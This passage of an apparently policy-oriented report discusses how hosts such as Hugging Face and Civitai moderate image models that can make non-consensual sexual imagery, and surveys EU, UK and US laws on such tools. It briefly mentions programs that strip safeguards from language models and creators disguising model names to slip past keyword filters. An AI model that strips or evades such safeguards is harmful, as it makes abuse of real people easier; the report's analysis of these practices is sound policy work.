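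If Hugging Face had blocked the seven image editors that failed the test, people who wanted to restore an old photograph would have lost them too. About a quarter of the requests in the third test were ordinary ones like this. Losing such uses is a good argument against blocking general tools, but a much weaker one against filtering requests, because a filter can reject a request to undress someone and still allow one to remove a background.

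People who remove safeguards from language models make a related argument. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that does this, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". Hugging Face had reason to sympathise, because commercial models had refused to help it analyse the break-in of July 2026. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, answers that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed makes misuse much easier.

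Stricter rules can also lead creators to disguise their models. Wang and colleagues found 66 models with disguised spellings of sexual or violent words in their names, presumably to get past keyword filters. Civitai's deepfake models had accurate names until the ban. Because the copies were hidden, casual users could find them only through the archivists' search site.

The most serious objection is that a host with the power to remove harmful models can also remove politically inconvenient ones. Gorwa and Veale warn that hosts face informal pressure from governments and copyright holders. Hugging Face removed a model relating to Xi Jinping on the basis of a licence, which shows how a rule written for other purposes can be used to remove politically inconvenient models. In 2025, the site was hosting two models of Vladimir Putin that Civitai had deleted. 404 Media noted that people might want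 these for mockery or criticism. The cases are about two years apart, and perhaps nobody complained about the Putin models, so they do not prove that Hugging Face favours one leader over another. But outsiders cannot rule out favouritism when the company gives few reasons for what it removes and keeps.

Some creators use political censorship to protect their models. Wang and colleagues found 12 models whose descriptions included a long, meaningless string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases. The creators said they added the phrases to deter theft. If someone copies the model to a host that screens for such phrases, the host may remove the copy. The phrases were unrelated to the models' ability to make images that the hosts' own policies restricted.

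These objections are less persuasive for models that generate sexual content depicting real people than for most other models. A moderator can enforce a rule requiring the subject's consent without taking a political position, and a host could exempt clearly non-sexual satire of public figures. Publishing a log of removals, with the rule applied and the source of the complaint for each, would let outsiders check whether the host applied its rules evenly.

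### Laws on tools for sexual imagery

Until recently, legislators focused on the images and the people who share them. Gorwa and Veale concluded in 2024 that model hosts fell into a gap between the laws on platforms and the laws on AI. Newer rules come closer to regulating the tools.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Position of a model host |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive on violence against women, 2024 | Making and then publishing fake sexual images of a person | Aimed at the person who does it |
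| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content that users upload | Must handle complaints; unclear when a model itself is illegal |
| EU ban on "nudifier" systems, 2026 | AI systems designed for NCII or lacking reasonable safeguards against it | Depends on whether the host counts as a provider |
| UK Online Safety Act, 2023 | Sharing sexual deepfakes; platforms' duties over illegal content | Duties cover illegal images more clearly than models |
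| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Publishing NCII, including deepfakes | Platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours; models are not mentioned |
| Minnesota's law against nudification | Services that undress people in pictures | Could apply to a host that runs such a service |

The European ban is the most relevant to the audit. It targets the companies that develop these systems and the people who use them to make intimate images of real people without consent. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, and the ban was to apply from 2 December. When they wrote in July, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, still had to adopt it.

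*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) relays the criticism that a ban on apps will miss its target because the tools are available one step earlier, on Hugging Face. That is probably too pessimistic about Spaces, the apps that Hugging Face runs on its own servers, because the second half of the ban could cover a general image editor without safeguards even if nobody designed it for abuse. It is harder to say whether the editor's provider is the person who wrote it or the company whose servers run it. Hugging Face could more plausibly claim to be a mere host for a downloadable file than for a Space that it runs itself.

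Britain first criminalised sharing sexual deepfakes, and in June 2025 Parliament passed an offence of creating them of adults. The government had also proposed to criminalise possessing or distributing image generators designed for child sexual abuse material. According to WIRED, as of July 2026 it planned to ban undressing apps by the end of the year. An offence of distributing image generators could apply to people who upload such models, and perhaps to a host that knowingly keeps one.

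In the United States, most of the pressure on companies has come from the states. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* cites a count of 37 state attorneys general who took action against xAI over sexual images made with Grok. xAI was an easier target than Hugging Face because it both made and ran the model.

Minnesota's law shows how hard it is to write a rule about tools. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, challenged it in court. A judge ruled against him in September 2026, and the delay of almost three months before he sued weakened the claim of urgent harm. Techdirt, which has no sympathy for Musk, still considers the law unconstitutional. The law covers pictures of the inner thigh as well as nudity, and it applies whether or not the person pictured consented. Read literally, it could prevent a host from offering an image editor to adults who want to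 alter photographs of themselves.
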